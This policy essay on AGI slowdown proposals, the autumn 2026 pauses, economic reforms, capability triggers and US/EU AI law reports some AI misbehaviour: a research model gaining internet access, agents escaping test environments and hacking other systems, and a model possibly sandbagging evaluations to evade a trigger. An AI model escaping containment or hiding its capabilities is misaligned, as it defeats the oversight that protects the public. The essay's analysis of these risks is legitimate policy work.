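The waits add up over several generations of models, so the total delay is longer than one waiting period, but only slightly, because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped slowing down might gain "an extra year or two", but 126 days is about a third of a year. Both teams used the AI Futures Project's model of how AI speeds up its own development, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

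Lifland would prefer to limit how much computation companies may use for AI research. He thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower progress, and he doubts that one country can gain enough time alone. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If the United States slowed down alone, it could gain only that much time before losing its lead. Amodei also wants cooperation with China, and the two governments have set up a hotline for reporting incidents, but he considers a halt neither feasible nor desirable.

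Many people who build these systems want the means to slow down. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the necessary technical and legal tools but doesn't yet call for a slowdown. One signatory warned that a slowdown would work only if it were international, and that doing it badly could make things worse.

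### Plan A

The most detailed proposal for an international agreement is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, by Thomas Larsen, Ryan Greenblatt, Daniel Kokotajlo and three others. Its "Plan A" is a story about how governments could delay superintelligence until 2040. In 2029, the United States and China agree not to race. All AI research becomes public, dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders, and all of them improve their models slowly together. The countries also deliberately enter a state of "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each could destroy the other's AI hardware if the agreement collapsed.

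The plan assumes that companies will probably build AI smarter than people within one to ten years, that no company will have much of a lead or slow down alone, and that people are unlikely to keep control if the race continues. It also assumes that even if a company made its AI obedient, a few people there could end up with more power than any government. If AGI is decades away, the first assumption is wrong and there is no urgent race for the agreement to stop.

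They call the plan a recommendation, not a prediction. They wrote it as a story because they think most AI policies look worse once somebody has to describe, year by year, how the policies would succeed. A story needs dates, so they put the agreement in 2029, though they would like something similar much sooner. If Hassabis's latest forecast is right, 2029 could easily be too late. Describing success year by year is a useful test, but a writer can pass it by assuming the hardest step. Here that step is persuading Washington and Beijing to sign, and the story has them do so just in time.

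If Plan A is wrong about timing, the burden it imposes would depend on what it limits. A cap on computation restricts companies from the first day, even if their models are harmless, while a cap on capabilities restricts them only when a model approaches it. If AGI turned out to be 40 years away, a cap on capabilities might restrict nobody for decades, and the main burden would be inspection. But it requires tests that can tell how capable a model is, whereas inspectors can check a cap on computation by counting chips.

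### The pauses of autumn 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some of their work this autumn, for different reasons. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it now trains its leading models without a live internet connection, and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

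In a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei says that Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the company's security and the model's alignment. The delay didn't follow an incident. As a separate experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new leading model for research that improves later ones.

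Amodei calls the six-week training delay "very substantial" in such a close race. Lifland estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect. Anthropic didn't stop its other research, so the run that starts in January can use whatever its researchers learn in the meantime. By Lifland's figures, the 14-day wait would gain more time than the training delay if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of fastest progress. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) is unimpressed by both measures. He assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of models will lead to the most dangerous capabilities, in which case the 14-day waits would total 84 days.

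These estimates measure the delay but not the better security that Anthropic wanted the six weeks for. One of StanislavKrym's readers also noted that the company is moving a significant number of researchers from improving models to safety work. The pauses show that a leading company can stop a large training programme and stay in business. But OpenAI's pause lasted 11 days and Anthropic's covered one run, so they are weak evidence about whether companies would accept a pause so long that they lost the lead.

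### Reforms that need time

Education, employment rules and taxes change slowly, so reforming them is most useful if AGI is far off. Suppose a two-year course costs $40,000, including lost wages, and raises a worker's pay by $10,000 a year. The worker breaks even six years after starting the course. If AI takes over the job five years after the course starts, the worker loses money, but if the job lasts for 20 years after the course ends, the worker gains $160,000 overall. School reforms take longer to affect the workforce, since a child who starts school in 2027 will start work in the 2040s.

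Narayanan and Kapoor recommend investing in things that become more valuable as automation spreads, such as training, public data and a reliable electricity grid. They also want stronger safety nets. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* similarly argues that not knowing how fast AI will displace workers is no excuse for failing to help them now.

Some economic policies would work at almost any speed of AI progress. *Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, July 2026), by two economists at Google DeepMind, evaluates eleven policies for managing disruption from AI. It judges each policy by how much it would protect people's welfare, how much power it would leave them, how feasible it is and how durable it would be across scenarios. Durability matters most for a government that can't tell which forecast is right, because a policy that is excellent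 for one future can be useless in another. Retraining, for example, helps people move between jobs but does little if there are few jobs left.

A Google DeepMind paper, also called *Economic Policy for AGI*, applies the same idea to 24 policies. Its scenarios range from mild disruption to a world that needs almost no human labour. It recommends starting with the policies that people would regret least, above all a negative income tax, with support for selected industries. The ranking comes from an automated, multi-agent method, so it is a structured judgment and not evidence from a trial.

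A negative income tax pays people with low incomes and reduces the payment as they earn more. Suppose the guarantee is $12,000 a year and the government withdraws 50 cents for every dollar earned. Someone with no income receives $12,000, someone who earns $12,000 receives $6,000, and the payment ends at $24,000. In a country with 200 million adults, suppose 5% have no income, 10% earn $12,000 and everyone else earns more than $24,000. The programme costs $240 billion a year. If AI then leaves a quarter of adults without income, and 10% still earn $12,000, the cost rises to $720 billion. Payments rise automatically as incomes fall, so the government doesn't have to pass a new law or predict how many people will lose their jobs.

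Bruenig (2026), in *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state*, argues that ordinary welfare programmes have the same advantage. At any time most Americans don't have a job, for example because they are children, pensioners or carers, and societies already know how to support such people. More productive technology should make this support easier to afford out of total output, but governments raise much of their money by taxing wages. In the example above, the programme's cost triples just as many workers stop paying income tax. Paying for it would require higher taxes on profits or capital. Agreeing on such a reform could take years, so it is worth preparing well before anyone needs it.

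Governments can also test policies on a small scale first. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic pledged $200 million for research trials and evaluations of promising public policies.

### How a trigger would work

A government that doesn't yet want the strongest measures can decide now what would make it adopt them. Stock exchanges already work this way. After the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, American regulators tightened the rules for halting trading. Exchanges now normally stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close. Because the threshold is agreed in advance, nobody has to argue during a fall about whether it is serious enough.

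A similar trigger could start Amodei's waiting period. The trigger could use the measure from METR's pilot experiment, in which people worked 1.8 times as fast with Claude Fable 5 as with Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier.

| Element | A possible rule |
|---|---|
| What is measured | How much faster researchers work with a company's newest model than with Claude Opus 4.6, on several tasks that the company hasn't seen |
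| Who measures it | Government evaluators inside the company, before it uses the model for its own research |
| At what level | An average speed-up of 5 times |
| Who acts | The US Commerce Secretary |
| How fast | The evaluators report within 3 days, and the wait starts within 14 |
| What happens | The company may not use the model for AI research for 60 to 90 days |
| How it ends | The wait expires unless the Secretary renews it and publishes the reasons |

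The right level for the trigger depends on how quickly the government can act. Suppose it wants the limit in place before the speed-up reaches 10 times, and that the speed-up grows by a factor of 1.8 every four months, as in the pilot. Models would then reach 10 times about 16 months after Opus 4.6, in mid-2027. If the response takes two weeks, the trigger can be set at 9.3 times. If it takes four months, the trigger has to be set at 5.6 times. If the government needs 18 months to bring a law into effect, it would have had to start before Opus 4.6 existed. One pilot can't establish that growth rate, but if growth is rapid at all, legislators have to authorize the response before the trigger goes off.

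Setting the level at 5 instead of 9.3 allows for errors in the test and for a slow response, but it also makes false alarms more likely. A false alarm would keep a company from using one model in its research for two or three months, but the company could still sell the model. Missing a real danger could do far more harm, so a low level makes sense for a mild and temporary measure. A long halt would need a higher level or several kinds of evidence.

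The usual objection is that AI could pass the threshold without anyone noticing. A model might do badly in a test on purpose, or the tasks might become too easy to show further improvement. A new method might also raise the speed-up from 4 to 20 in a single generation, so the alarm would come after the danger point. Testing models during training would shorten the gap between measurements but wouldn't help against a model that hid its ability. It makes sense to add a second trigger that doesn't rely on the model's cooperation, such as the amount of computation a company uses for automated research.

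People can also rewrite a threshold as they approach it. In February, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026). Amodei now says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he doesn't say what observation would persuade him. A threshold in law is harder to change, though a government that fears falling behind China might find a reason to change it. The rule in the table therefore starts the wait automatically and requires officials to justify any exception in public, which makes it harder for them to give way quietly but doesn't prevent them from giving way.

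Economic triggers have a longer history. In the United States, unemployment benefits last longer when a state's unemployment rate rises past certain levels. This trigger might be too slow for AI. Imas expects AI to affect wages before employment, so incomes could fall for some time before the extra help began. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) also argue in *How and when does AGI transform the economy?* that the economy will change most once AI agents can work well together, whereas most benchmarks test one agent at a time. A government that watched only those benchmarks and the unemployment rate could miss both falling wages and agents' progress in working together.

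### What the law says in December 2026

The United States has no federal law specifically for the most advanced models. A June executive order called for a voluntary framework under which companies give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. That month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) concludes that the result is licensing in practice. This lets the government act quickly, but companies can't tell in advance what standard they must meet.

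The White House has since added an accord on superintelligence. Hashim and colleagues report that its SI Force has given leading developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. California has required large developers since January to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents.

Congress has moved more slowly. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. Senate proposals ranged from a "kill switch" for AI to a ban on superintelligence, and senators expected none of them to advance soon, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026). Three stronger proposals now under consideration would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models.

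| Law or proposal | Main requirements | View it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Outside evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Useful under any forecast |
| MONITOR Act (bill) | Approval before an advanced model's release | AGI may be near |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, binding standards, possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | AGI may be near |
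| EU AI Act, rules for particular uses | Stricter duties for uses such as hiring and credit | AI is a normal technology |
| EU AI Act, rules for the largest models | Testing, risk reduction, security and incident reports | Useful under any forecast |

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills. It would cover internal use and let the government in effect ban fully automated AI research. Most of its measures would start only 18 months after it passed, though the Commerce Secretary's power to order an emergency halt would begin almost at once. All three bills expire with this Congress in January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. If the SAFE AI Act passed in June 2027, most of it would take effect in December 2028, around the start of Hassabis's range for AGI. Most of its requirements, which suit a short route, would therefore start on a timetable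 suited to a long one.

The companies asking for these laws also influence them. A draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating was leaked in October. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that it was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it harder than it is now to block a dangerous release. Six weeks later, Amodei proposed letting the government block both releases and internal training. Legislators have good reason to ask which text Anthropic will support when they vote.

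The European Union has more law in force. Since August, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026). On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission might open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI this month because their agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't apply to such tests because it exempts research. If they are right, the law has a gap where the short route is most dangerous, inside companies before they sell anything.

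The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. This threshold is also a trigger, and it can quickly go out of date. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a model that took 10²⁵ FLOP to train when the Act came into force in August 2024 would now take about 8×10²³, so a developer could match it today while staying far below the threshold. The Commission can change the threshold. It can also classify a model as posing systemic risk for other reasons, but only after it becomes aware of the model.

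### What strict measures cost

Strict measures tend to concentrate power. Large companies can afford licensing but small ones may not be able to, so fewer companies remain. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that a flaw in one widely used model would then affect everything built on it, just as worms spread in the 2000s through computers that all ran Windows. Fewer outside researchers could study the best models. Plan A also warns of concentrated power, but expects the race to produce it. It therefore proposes publishing all research and letting more companies catch up. That weakens the leading companies but also helps anyone who secretly breaks the agreement, so the plan depends on inspectors finding hidden data centres.

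Slowing AI down also delays its benefits. Amodei says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years. About 60 million people die each year, so if advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay means six million more deaths. In a population of eight billion, the delay would save as many lives on average if it lowered the chance of human extinction by 0.075 percentage points. Someone who puts the risk at 10% and thinks a year of safety work would reduce it noticeably will accept the delay, while someone who thinks AGI is far off, or that extinction is nearly impossible, will see only the lost benefits. Those losses are smaller if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about adoption, because hospitals and businesses that need decades to make use of the models they already have would lose less from a year without better ones.

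Enforcement may become harder every year. Suppose a dangerous model costs $1 billion to train today. If algorithms improve threefold a year and chips give 1.5 times as much computation per dollar each year, training the same model will cost about $11 million in three years and $540,000 in five. Inspectors can monitor a few enormous data centres, but they can't monitor everyone who has half a million dollars. Limits on training can therefore delay the first dangerous systems much more easily than they can stop others from building similar ones later. The delay is valuable mainly if people use it to build defences that will still work when such systems are cheap.
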